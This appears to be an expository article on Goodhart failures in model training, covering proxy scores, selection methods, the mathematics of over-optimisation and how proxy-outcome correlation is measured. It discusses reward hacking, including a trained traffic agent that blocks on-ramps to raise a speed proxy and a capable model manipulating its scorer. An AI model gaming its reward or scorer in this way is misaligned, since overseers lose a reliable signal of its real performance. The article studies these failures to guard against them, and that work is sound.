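# Goodhart failures in model training: optimising proxy scores instead of true outcomes

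## Proxy scores, outcomes and how training selects for a score

A Goodhart failure happens when people optimise a measurement that stands in for something they care about, and the thing they care about stops improving or gets worse. In machine learning, this usually happens during training. Developers want an outcome that is hard to measure, so they train on a proxy score, which is easier to measure and tends to rise with the outcome. This often works, but sometimes the score rises without the outcome improving, and a developer who watches only the score will not notice.

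A developer might build a model that writes study questions to help students reading a textbook do better in an exam. Testing whether a question helps means giving students the question and its answer, setting them the exam, and comparing their marks with those of students who had not seen the question. The developer has to repeat this for each question. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Which Questions Improve Learning the Most?*, built such a question writer and used a language model to simulate a student taking the exams. They judged a full comparison with human learners impractical, because people tire and a session has room for only a few exam items. It takes much less work to ask a language model to rate how relevant and necessary each question is to the text, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (essential). This rating is called *salience* and requires no exam.

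The gain in exam marks is the *outcome*, the result the developer wants. Salience is a *proxy score*, a measurable quantity that training selects for in place of the outcome. The *discrepancy* is the proxy score minus the outcome, once both are on the same scale. Suppose questions rated 5 usually add two marks, so the developer takes a rating of 5 to mean two marks. If one such question adds only half a mark, its discrepancy is one and a half marks. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses the same sign. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the proxy score from the outcome and calls the result the proxy gap, so a question whose rating overstates the gain in marks has a negative gap.

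*Optimisation pressure* is how strongly training or selection favours high proxy scores. In the simplest picture, from Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (2018), somebody sets a threshold and allows only what scores at or above it. A higher threshold means more pressure.

Someone also has to decide what counts as the true outcome. A developer who cares about understanding should treat exam marks as another proxy. Lee and colleagues point out that an exam full of rote memorisation would give a low value to questions that are useful in other ways.

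### Four ways to select for a score

The simplest method is *filtering*. The developer scores every question in an existing pool, discards those below a threshold and trains the model on the rest. Training itself does not use the score. The model learns to imitate the remaining examples, which now lean towards high salience. Selection pressure increases as the share kept gets smaller, so it is mild when the developer keeps the highest-scoring half and much stronger when they keep only the top hundredth. Filtering can only select questions that are already in the pool. A strict threshold also leaves little data to train on, a trade-off that Lee and colleagues raise for their own method, so a model may perform poorly after harsh filtering even if the score is a good one.

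*Rejection sampling* replaces the fixed pool with the model's own output. The model writes candidate questions, a scorer rates them, and the developer fine-tunes (further trains) the model on those above a threshold. Lee and colleagues generated one question per textbook section, which selects only weakly for the score. Generating twenty per section and keeping only the top one would select much more strongly. Repeating the cycle would also strengthen the selection, because the second round draws its candidates from a model that the first round has already changed. After several rounds, the model may write questions that the original would almost never have produced.

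*Best-of-n* involves no training. The model writes n answers to the same prompt and the user gets the one with the highest proxy score. The pressure comes from n, but it grows slowly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measure it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For best-of-n it has an exact formula:

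$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With one answer the divergence is zero. With 16 it is about 1.8, with 1,000 about 5.9, and with 60,000 about 10. The answers still come from the unchanged model, so the search stays close to what that model would write anyway. That doesn't make it safe: a statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), warns that choosing the top answer under a flawed scorer can make the problem worse. (Gao and colleagues treat "rejection sampling" as another name for best-of-n. The two differ in an important way, since only rejection sampling, in the sense above, changes the model.)

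The most powerful of the four is *reinforcement learning against a reward model*. A *reward model* is trained to predict judgements, usually human ones. People compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to give a higher score to the answer they prefer in each pair. The question writer then produces a question, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the writer to make high-scoring questions more likely. This repeats many times, with each adjustment building on the last. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows roughly with the logarithm of n.

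Developers usually add a brake. Wang and colleagues give the standard objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here π is the model in training, r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and π_ref is a reference copy of the model, usually from before this stage. The constant β sets how strongly the model is penalised for moving away from that copy. A larger β weakens the optimisation pressure, as does stopping sooner. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had little benefit beyond that of stopping sooner, though they caution that this may depend on their training settings. In the same experiments, more comparison data and larger reward models gave better outcomes without reducing the optimisation pressure, presumably because they leave less discrepancy between the score and the true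 outcome to exploit.

The reward can also come from AI judges or automatic checks, such as unit tests for code, which Wang and colleagues also cover. Developers can combine methods. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current version September 2026) treats reward models, rejection sampling and reinforcement learning as parts of one toolkit for the training that follows instruction tuning. A single model can go through several rounds of selection, on different scores, before anyone outside the company uses it.

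### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and in most countries the breakdown was worst for the measure the bank had picked. The British economist Charles Goodhart described the problem at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, in a paper that the Reserve Bank of Australia lists as the first to mention the law. Goodhart wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon it ...". In a first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

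The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was building on Keith Hoskin, who had worded it similarly a year earlier.

Neither wording includes a mechanism. Manheim and Garrabrant list four, and they call for different remedies.

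*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise. If the score is the outcome plus random error, the top scorers tend to have both a good outcome and an error in their favour. Some questions get a 5 because the rater was generous that day, so the top-rated questions add fewer marks than their ratings would predict. This affects every inexact score, but it is the mildest of the four types because, under simple assumptions about the noise, the outcome still rises with the score.

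*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches unfamiliar cases where the old relationship between score and outcome no longer holds. Among ordinary questions, those that cover more of the passage may help more, but a question that strings together every term in the chapter gets a 5 and teaches nothing. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal failures to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases. A developer can estimate noise from ordinary data, but those data contain few or no questions as strange as this one.

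*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the score in a way that doesn't change the outcome. For example, good questions tend to mention a passage's key terms because their writers understood it, but a model that learns to insert key terms raises its questions' salience scores without making them more useful. Manheim and Garrabrant apply the term only to interventions, not to selection among existing options. Gao and colleagues apply it to any case where a reward model has learned a feature, such as answer length, that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. They expect such cases to look much like regressional Goodhart in their experiments.

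*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. A publisher who learns that a tutoring company buys questions based on their salience ratings can write questions to please the rater without making the effort to help students. A model in training could also be that second party if it were capable enough to manipulate its scorer. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

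### Slower, flat or falling

When people say that a proxy "diverged" from its outcome, they could mean three different things. In an invented example, training lifts the average salience rating from 3 to almost 5, and the developer expects the exam gain to rise from 10 marks to 18 as a result. The gain might reach only 14 but still be rising, in which case the developer should discount the score and carry on. It might reach 12 and stay there however high the ratings go, in which case more training would waste money. Or it might reach 12 and then drop to 7, in which case the developer should go back to an earlier version. The score overstates the progress in all three cases. Over-optimisation, meaning optimisation past the point where a higher proxy score stops improving the outcome, covers only the second and third.

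*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) formally distinguishes three cases by what happens to the average outcome as the threshold on the proxy rises without limit. The law is *benign* when the correlation between score and outcome falls to zero among the top scorers but the outcome still approaches its maximum. It is *weak* when the outcome stays below its maximum, and *strong* when the outcome falls to its minimum. The benign case shows how little Strathern's sentence implies by itself, because salience could cease to be a good measure, in the sense that it no longer ranks the best questions correctly, while selecting on it still helps students.

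Their strong case is also stricter than what most people mean by a fall. When a training run stops, the outcome may be below its peak but still above its starting value. In the invented example, the students start at 10 and peak at 12, so a drop to 7 leaves them worse off than before training, while a drop to 11 does not. A report of falling outcomes should therefore compare the final outcome with both the peak and the starting value.

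### Overfitting and wrongly learned goals

*Overfitting*, in which a model does well on its training examples and worse on new ones, can look like a bad proxy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard it as an instance of Goodhart's law, with performance on the training sample as the proxy and performance on unseen data as the outcome, and Gao and colleagues say much the same. Their reasoning is sound, but the remedy is different, because more examples of the same kind reduce overfitting and don't fix a score that measures the wrong thing. The developer can tell the two problems apart by testing the question writer on new chapters. If salience drops there, the model has overfitted; if it stays high and exam marks don't change, the score is at fault. The distinction is somewhat less clear for reward models, because they learn from a finite set of comparisons, and part of their discrepancy is estimation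 error that more comparisons would reduce.

The other problem is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the score is right but the model learns the wrong lesson from it. If the developer pays for real exams and trains on the marks, but every textbook in the training set prints its examinable terms in bold, the model may learn to ask about bold words. This helps students with those books, so no correction to the score would have prevented it. The fault appears only with a book that uses bold for something else. Wang and colleagues list goal misgeneralisation among the "synonymous or closely related" terms for reward hacking. The two seem related but not synonymous, because the remedy for goal misgeneralisation is more varied training material, not a better score.

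### What each kind of evidence can establish

A developer can use mathematical results to work out what follows from given assumptions, for instance that the outcome can fall if discrepancies are occasionally enormous. Finding out whether salience has such discrepancies takes evidence about salience itself. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical work on how often discrepancies are distributed this way in real applications.

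A correlation study takes little work and comes closer to testing the actual score. The researcher measures salience and exam gain for a few hundred questions and checks whether they correlate. A correlation near zero is a good reason to doubt the score, provided the ratings in the sample varied enough to reveal a relationship. A high correlation is weaker evidence for the score than it looks, because it was measured on questions that nobody had yet selected for salience.

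Filtering experiments address that weakness by training on the selected data. Researchers train otherwise identical models on data selected using different scores, then compare outcomes. Lee and colleagues did this and found that selecting for salience, or for expected information gain (how much an answer should reduce uncertainty on average), raised those scores but not exam marks. Such a comparison can show that one score is a worse training target than another, but only at the thresholds the researchers tried. If filtering by one score leaves far fewer examples than filtering by the other, the amount of data may explain part of the difference.

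To find a turning point, researchers have to increase the optimisation pressure in steps and measure the outcome at each one. This gives the most direct evidence on whether improvement slows, stops or reverses, but repeating the measurement is expensive. Gao and colleagues avoided that expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges and training smaller reward models to imitate it. They could then measure the "true" score as often as they liked. They acknowledge that their experiments therefore leave out any mismatch between what human judges pick and what people really want.

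Released systems have real users and are trained under full commercial pressure, conditions that laboratory experiments don't quite reproduce. A well-documented failure in a released system proves that the problem occurs in practice. Its cause is harder to identify because a company typically changes several things between versions and seldom releases a second version that differs only in the training score. Public cases are also limited to failures that somebody noticed, so they are a poor guide to how often proxies fail.

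## What mathematics predicts when a correlated score is maximised

A developer can't predict the effect of selecting the top-rated questions just from knowing that salience and exam gain correlate in an ordinary pool. The result also depends on the shape of the two distributions, especially among the highest scores, and on whether the discrepancy varies with the outcome.

### The normal case

In the simplest case, the score and the outcome jointly follow a normal distribution, the bell curve extended to two quantities. The average outcome then rises in a straight line with the score. A developer who keeps the top fraction *a* of the pool raises the average outcome by

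$$\text{gain} = \rho \times i(a) \times \sigma_G$$

where ρ is the correlation in the whole pool and σ_G is the standard deviation of the outcome. The *selection intensity* i(a) is the number of standard deviations by which the average kept score exceeds the pool's average score.

For the top 20%, the selection intensity is 1.40. The average outcome rises by 0.14 standard deviations with a correlation of 0.1, by 0.70 with 0.5, and by 1.26 with 0.9. If exam gains have a standard deviation of 5 marks, these are increases of 0.7, 3.5 and 6.3 marks. A perfectly correlated score would give 1.40 standard deviations, so the correlation is the share of the possible gain that the developer gets.

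A weak proxy therefore improves the outcome only slightly, but it does no harm. Keeping only the top 1% raises the intensity to 2.67, and even at a correlation of 0.1 the gain grows to 0.27 standard deviations. The outcome never starts to fall as selection gets stricter. The main drawback is that the developer discards 80% or 99% of the data for a small improvement.

Majka and El-Mhamdi prove a matching result for very high thresholds, and they let the discrepancy ξ correlate with the outcome G. As the threshold m on the score M grows,

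$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M>m] \sim \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Cov}(G,\xi)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(\xi)+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G,\xi)}\; m$$

The assumption that the outcome varies more than the discrepancy makes the numerator positive. But the numerator is the covariance between outcome and score, so in the normal case any positive correlation in the pool guarantees that harder selection helps.

They also prove that the correlation between score and outcome among the selected items falls to zero as the threshold rises. The average outcome of those items can still rise. If the correlation is 0.5 in the whole pool, it is 0.26 within the top 20% by score and 0.18 within the top 1%, yet the selected group's average outcome goes from 0.70 to 1.33 standard deviations above the pool's. The correlation falls because the selected scores bunch just above the threshold, while the outcomes at any given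 score are as scattered as before. A developer can therefore hardly use the score to pick out the better questions within the group.

### Why the tail of the discrepancy matters

El-Mhamdi and Hoang write the score as M = G + ξ, outcome plus discrepancy, and for most of their results they assume that the two parts are independent. The correlation in the whole pool then depends only on ε, the standard deviation of the discrepancy divided by that of the outcome:

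$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

They then study the correlation inside the top fraction as that fraction shrinks. The result depends largely on the *tail* of the discrepancy, meaning how quickly values become rarer as they get more extreme. This happens much faster in a normal distribution than in a *power law*, where the density at x falls as x to the power −k and enormous errors occasionally occur.

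Suppose the outcome is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution. However large an exponential discrepancy already is, the chance that it is larger by at least a given further amount stays the same. Once the threshold passes 1, every kept item must have a positive discrepancy, and raising the threshold further removes the same fraction of items at every outcome level. The mix of outcomes among the kept items therefore stops changing, and their average stays constant.

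With a power law, discrepancies above x exceed it by x/(k−2) on average, so the larger the discrepancy an item needs, the further it tends to overshoot. If k = 3.5 and the threshold is 10, an item with an outcome of 0 needs a discrepancy of at least 10 to be kept, and such items score 16.7 on average when they are. An item with an outcome of 1 needs a discrepancy of only 9, and the average score if it is kept is 16. Among the kept items, the worse ones therefore tend to score higher, and the correlation between score and outcome turns negative. As the threshold rises further, the outcome has less influence on which items are kept, and in this model the average outcome falls back to, but not below, what it was with no selection.

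The table shows three cases, each with a correlation of 0.9 across the whole pool. The entries are average outcomes, in standard deviations above the pool's average.

| Distributions | Top 50% | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal outcome, normal discrepancy | 0.72 | 1.58 | 2.40 | 3.03 |
| Bounded outcome, exponential discrepancy | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Bounded outcome, power-law discrepancy (k = 3.5) | 0.84 | 1.39 | 0.96 | 0.46 |

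A developer who selected the top half and then the top tenth would see improvement in all three cases. Only harder selection separates them.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rule of thumb, selecting no smaller a fraction than ε. This limits selection to about the top half at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is an order-of-magnitude estimate for small ε, derived from the cases where the outcome is bounded and the discrepancy follows an exponential or power-law distribution. It does not cover the normal case, where the correlation within the selected group remains substantial down to a fraction of roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), or about one item in 50 billion when the overall correlation is 0.99.

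The rule looks too strict even for the distributions it covers. In the table's last row, the outcome peaks near the top 10%, not the top half, and in the exponential case it levels off at the top 14%. The paper's constants seem to put the variance of the uniform distribution, 1/12, in the wrong place.

When the outcome and the discrepancy both follow power laws, the result depends on which has the thicker tail. If the outcome's tail is thicker, the correlation between score and outcome among the selected items approaches 1 as selection becomes stricter. If the discrepancy's tail is thicker, the correlation eventually turns negative, though in the example that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, this happens only at about the top one in four million.

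### Four regimes, and two meanings of "weak" and "strong"

The normal case is benign in Majka and El-Mhamdi's terms. They also define weak and strong regimes, and a fourth with *no* Goodhart effect, in which the average outcome goes to its maximum and the score also stays positively correlated with the outcome above every high threshold.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "weak" and "strong" differently. They called the law weak when the correlation in the top group goes to zero, making further selection useless, and strong when the correlation turns negative, making further selection harmful. The power-law row in the table is strong in their sense because the outcome falls from its peak, but only weak in the later sense because the average settles at the midpoint of the range and not at the bottom. The meaning of a "strong Goodhart" result therefore depends on which definition is used.

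When the discrepancy and the outcome are not independent, the results can be much worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the outcome, but has a thicker tail where the outcome is worse. Selection then drives the average outcome towards minus infinity. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which large discrepancies go with small outcomes, and the outcome sinks to its minimum of zero. It sinks faster when the discrepancy's tail is thinner, so tail thickness does not reliably predict the damage when the two quantities depend on each other.

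A small simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrates such dependence. They sampled 100,000 versions of a simple recommendation algorithm and scored each with a model that underestimated how hooked users become on what they have already seen. The scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the true values. The top-scoring version scored 61,099 but had a true value of 986, while the best version had a true value of 56,539. They call the example suggestive, not compelling.

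### A penalty on drift does not always help

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the usual KL penalty does not always keep extreme scores out of reach. Their result applies when the reference model's scores are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In that case, for any target score, however high, and any limit on the KL divergence, however small, some model beats the target and stays within the limit.

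The construction raises the combined probability of all answers that score above some huge value t to c/t, for a constant c. These answers then add at least about c to the average score. Because the score has a heavy tail, they were not astronomically rare to begin with, so making them this common adds little divergence from the reference model, and that divergence shrinks to zero as t grows. If the outcome is light-tailed, a model this close to the reference can't have a much better average outcome, so the average score can grow without bound while the average outcome stays about the same.

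They also prove that if the outcome and the discrepancy are independent and light-tailed (both normal, for example) and the outcome has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the average outcome without limit.

To see which theorem applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. An adversarial search for text that Starling would score very highly found none with a score high enough to justify the divergence needed to produce it. These results are fair evidence that the models' scores have light tails, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

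Even a light-tailed error can stop the outcome from improving with the score if the error depends on the outcome. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, the outcome is normally distributed, and the score is exact unless the outcome lies within one standard deviation of the mean. For this middle group, the score has a normal error with twice the outcome's standard deviation. The error averages zero at every level of the outcome. But a score of 10 requires an error of about 5 standard deviations in the middle group or, outside that group, a true outcome 10 standard deviations above the mean, so nearly all the highest scores come from the middle group. Kwa and colleagues give zero as the limit of the average outcome. A direct calculation gives one standard deviation above the mean, but in either case the average outcome stops improving however high the score goes.

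The heavy-tail theorem also proves only that bad models exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think score and divergence would more likely both grow during training, in which case the outcome could improve.

### A rare answer that wins

A score that is highly correlated with the outcome can pick the wrong answer even without an unusual distribution. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt. The score gives 60% weight to the outcome, which is the probability that an answer is acceptable, and 40% to an irrelevant feature that raters happened to reward.

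| Answer | Probability before training | Outcome | Irrelevant feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Common and mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Rare and bad | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before training, the average outcome is 0.743 and the score correlates with the outcome at 0.88. A developer using the normal formula would expect almost the full gain from such a score.

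With a KL penalty of strength β, ideal training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(score/β) and rescales, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. At β = 0.1 the average outcome rises to 0.82, mostly because the model gives the mediocre answer less often. The average peaks at about 0.86 near β = 0.035, where the rare bad answer has grown from 2% to about 7% of the output, and falls to 0.78 at β = 0.01. Below about β = 0.008 the model is worse than it was before training, and with no penalty it always gives the bad answer, for an outcome of 0.4. Best-of-n sampling has the same weakness. With 100 samples, the bad answer appears at least once 87% of the time and is always selected when it does, so the average outcome is 0.47.

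The correlation was high because the two common answers make up 98% of the sample and their scores are in the right order. In the limit, maximisation selects only the highest-scoring answer, and an answer that makes up 2% of the sample has little effect on the correlation. A developer could catch this particular fault by reading the highest-scoring answers, if the sample is large enough to contain the rare one.

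### What a score leaves out

Selection can also do harm when no single answer is highly unusual, because a model may raise its score by sacrificing something the score omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with L attributes, all of which a person values. Resources limit how much of everything the person can have at once. The optimiser's proxy rises with some of the attributes and omits the rest.

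Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles at some state, every attribute omitted from the score ends at its lowest possible value. This is because the optimiser can keep reducing an omitted attribute until it reaches its minimum, and spend the freed resources on an attribute that counts. Suppose a question writer has a length limit and a score that rewards coverage of key terms but ignores clarity. The writer would give up clarity to cover more terms until no clarity remained. The minimum might still be tolerable.

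The second theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for optimising a proxy to drive the person's utility down to any chosen level or below. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The condition holds if and only if, for any level of utility, any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it includes, and any attribute it omits, optimisation eventually takes utility to that level or below, provided the omitted attribute can fall low enough. One sufficient condition relies mainly on diminishing returns. As each attribute grows, the utility it yields per unit of resource must keep falling and tend to zero, and there are also technical conditions on how utility and resource costs add up.

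Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender that has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two the designers put in the proxy, utility eventually drops below its starting level. In the case plotted over time, utility rises first.

This model does not use the correlation between the proxy and the true outcome, so a high correlation offers no protection. The harm arises when the optimiser is free to reduce attributes that the proxy omits. If the optimiser must hold those attributes fixed, and the proxy scores the others as the person values them, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. Revising the proxy frequently also prevents the harm, provided that the optimiser wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the revisions.

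### How good a proxy would have to be

Skalse, Howe and colleagues set the strictest standard for a proxy in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They compare *policies*, which in reinforcement learning are rules for choosing actions (a language model is one). A proxy is *hackable* if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order to the true reward, and *unhackable* otherwise.

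Almost no proxy is unhackable over the set of all stationary policies, including those that choose actions at random. The proxy must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards must be the same for every policy. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so the proxy and the true reward are both linear in those frequencies. Unless they increase in the same direction or one is constant, some small change in the frequencies will raise one and lower the other. Considering only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy doesn't help, because that set still leaves room for small changes in every direction.

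With a finite list of policies the result reverses. If at least two of them behave differently, there is always a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without matching the true reward's full ranking. Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to show that a small change to a proxy can make it hackable. Suppose three rooms matter equally and the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because the robot would rather clean the attic than both other rooms.

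This theorem is about what could go wrong. A proxy can be hackable because of two policies that training never reaches, and Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a more practical standard. They start from a base policy, such as the model before optimisation, and require only that proxy and true reward correlate on the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. They then prove a lower bound on the change in the true reward:

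$$\frac{\Delta G}{\sigma_G} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta M}{\sigma_M} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here ΔG and ΔM are the changes in average true reward and average proxy reward from the base policy. The last term contains the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. When rare behaviour becomes common, it increases much more than KL divergence does.

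The bound also applies to simple filtering, where keeping the top fraction *a* gives a chi-squared divergence of 1/a − 1, or 4 for the top 20%. With a correlation of 0.9 and normally distributed scores, keeping the top 20% must raise the average outcome by at least 0.59 standard deviations, whatever the shape of the outcome's distribution and however the discrepancy depends on it. The rise was 1.26 in the fully normal case. At a correlation of 0.5, the bound for the top 20% is negative, so it guarantees nothing. At 0.9, the bound falls to zero when selection tightens to about the top 4%. At 0.99, it still guarantees a rise of 1.27 standard deviations for the top 1%, where the rule of thumb required a correlation of 0.99995. These rises are measured from the starting point, so the outcome may already be past its peak even when the bound is positive.

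Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in five settings. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy but failed when optimised without restraint. In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true aim was short commutes. The trained cars blocked the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 to about −57,000. When they trained with a chi-squared penalty instead, it rose to about −1,150. Earlier researchers had chosen several of the five settings as examples of reward hacking, so the results do not show how common such proxies are.

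### Is harmful over-optimisation the default?

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues from some of these theorems that harm from continued optimisation is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, and that developers therefore need a principled limit on optimisation.

1. Training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective. The model can represent only some functions, the data are finite, and the training algorithm stops short of the best solution.
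2. The objective is itself only an approximation of what the developer wants, because nobody can write human preferences down completely.
3. There is therefore always a discrepancy between the score and the outcome, and what it does under strong optimisation depends mainly on whether its tail is thicker than the outcome's.
4. In a general-purpose system the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions that the score leaves unconstrained, so a thinner tail is unlikely.
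5. Since nobody can express the outcome formally, nobody can know the tails or locate the breaking point in advance.
6. Developers should therefore limit optimisation, either by stopping early with a safety margin or by restricting what the model can represent.

They also argue that in increasingly autonomous systems the failure would be a loss of human control. This claim depends on further assumptions about the goals such systems acquire.

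It is hard to dispute that training and objectives are imperfect, but this establishes only that the score differs from the true outcome. Whether harder selection helps depends on how they differ. In the normally distributed case, it still helps even when the discrepancy is large.

Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs cover particular families of distributions, and say the results suggest that relative tail thickness is the main factor. This seems doubtful when score and outcome depend on each other, as they very likely do in practice. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's dependent example, the damage is greater when the tail is thinner, and Gans's example has no heavy tail at all. So even a developer who managed to establish that the tails were thin could not assume that optimisation was safe.

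The argument depends mostly on the step from many unconstrained dimensions to a heavy tail, which Maier and colleagues support with a general consideration, not a measurement. The number of dimensions doesn't determine whether the tail is heavy. Many small, independent errors added together tend towards a normal distribution, which is the harmless case, although a single heavy-tailed error among them would make the total heavy-tailed. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked light-tailed. A salience rating between 1 and 5 can't have a heavy tail, but once every question gets a 5, the score no longer constrains the outcome.

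The theorems also don't fully match how models are trained. El-Mhamdi and Hoang, like Majka and El-Mhamdi, model optimisation as keeping the top items from a fixed distribution while the threshold rises indefinitely. Filtering a dataset is much like this, but no real filter gets near the limit. A pool of 100,000 questions is too small to show what happens when only one in four million is kept. Reinforcement learning can go much further, but it does so by changing the distribution that the answers come from. Maier and colleagues handle this by applying the theorems to a distribution over whole trained models, as if a developer trained a huge number of them and kept those with the best scores. In practice, developers train a few models in many small steps, and none of these theorems covers the results of that process.

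"Plausible default" is a judgement about general-purpose systems that the mathematics has not established. The more specific claim, that nobody can calculate the breaking point beforehand, is better supported. This matters less than it seems for a question writer, because the developer can set an exam at intervals during training and stop when the marks stop rising. No such exam covers the whole outcome for a system meant to satisfy people's preferences in general, so the case for some limit is stronger. Not knowing the breaking point is a reason to set a limit, but it also makes the limit hard to set, because a safety margin has to be measured from that point.

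## How the correlation between a proxy and its outcome is measured

Training a separate model on every possible score is expensive, so developers usually start by checking which score correlates best with the outcome on existing data. The measured correlation depends on which coefficient they use, what they count as one data point, and how noisy and varied their sample is.

### Pearson and Spearman correlation

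The *Pearson correlation* measures how closely score and outcome follow a straight line. With M for the score and G for the outcome, as before,

$$r = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(M,G)}{\sigma_M\,\sigma_G}$$

The covariance in the numerator is positive when above-average scores tend to go with above-average outcomes. Dividing by the two standard deviations removes the units and puts the result between −1 and 1. The *Spearman correlation* applies the same formula to ranks instead of values, so it depends only on how similarly the score and the outcome order the items.

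Suppose five questions with salience ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 add 0, 1, 2, 3 and 14 marks. The Spearman correlation is 1 because both orderings match, but the Pearson correlation is 0.83 because the points don't lie on a straight line. Spearman suits a developer who only needs to rank questions. The selection-gain formula predicts the size of the gain, so it requires Pearson. Neither coefficient gives special weight to the highest scores, which selection keeps. In Gans's example, the Pearson correlation was 0.88 even though the highest-scoring answer was the worst.

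### Items, answers to one prompt, and trained models

A developer can compute either coefficient at three levels. The *item-level* correlation pools questions from many textbook sections and treats each question as a data point. It shows whether highly rated questions in the pool tend to help more.

The *within-prompt* correlation is measured only among questions written for the same section. Best-of-n depends on this correlation because it chooses among answers to one prompt, and so do many reinforcement learning algorithms, because they make an answer more likely when it scores above the average for its prompt. The within-prompt and item-level correlations can differ a lot. If some sections are easy to write good questions for, and the rater gives every question on those sections a high rating, the item-level correlation will be high even if the rater can't tell which of four questions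 on a section is best.

At the *training level*, each data point is a whole trained model, so twenty data points require twenty training runs. The developer trains several models on different scores, or on one score to different degrees, and checks whether the models whose scores rose most also produced the largest exam gains.

Only correlations measured at the training level show what happens when a model is optimised for the score. The other two levels use questions written before anyone optimised for the score, so they can miss the causal and extremal Goodhart effects that training may introduce. Even a training-level correlation covers only the starting models, algorithms and amounts of training that somebody tried.

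### A judge that correlates with quality but picks badly

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how far item-level and prompt-level correlations can diverge. The study used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, and four answers to each prompt from Llama models of broadly similar quality. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with quality labels that came with the data.

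Across all the answers, the correlation was 0.47. After subtracting each prompt's average score and average label, it was 0.27. Landesberg also computed *recovery*, the share of the possible selection gain that the judge captures:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's pick} - \text{random pick}}{\text{best answer} - \text{random pick}}$$

Each term is an average quality over all prompts. Recovery was 21%. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

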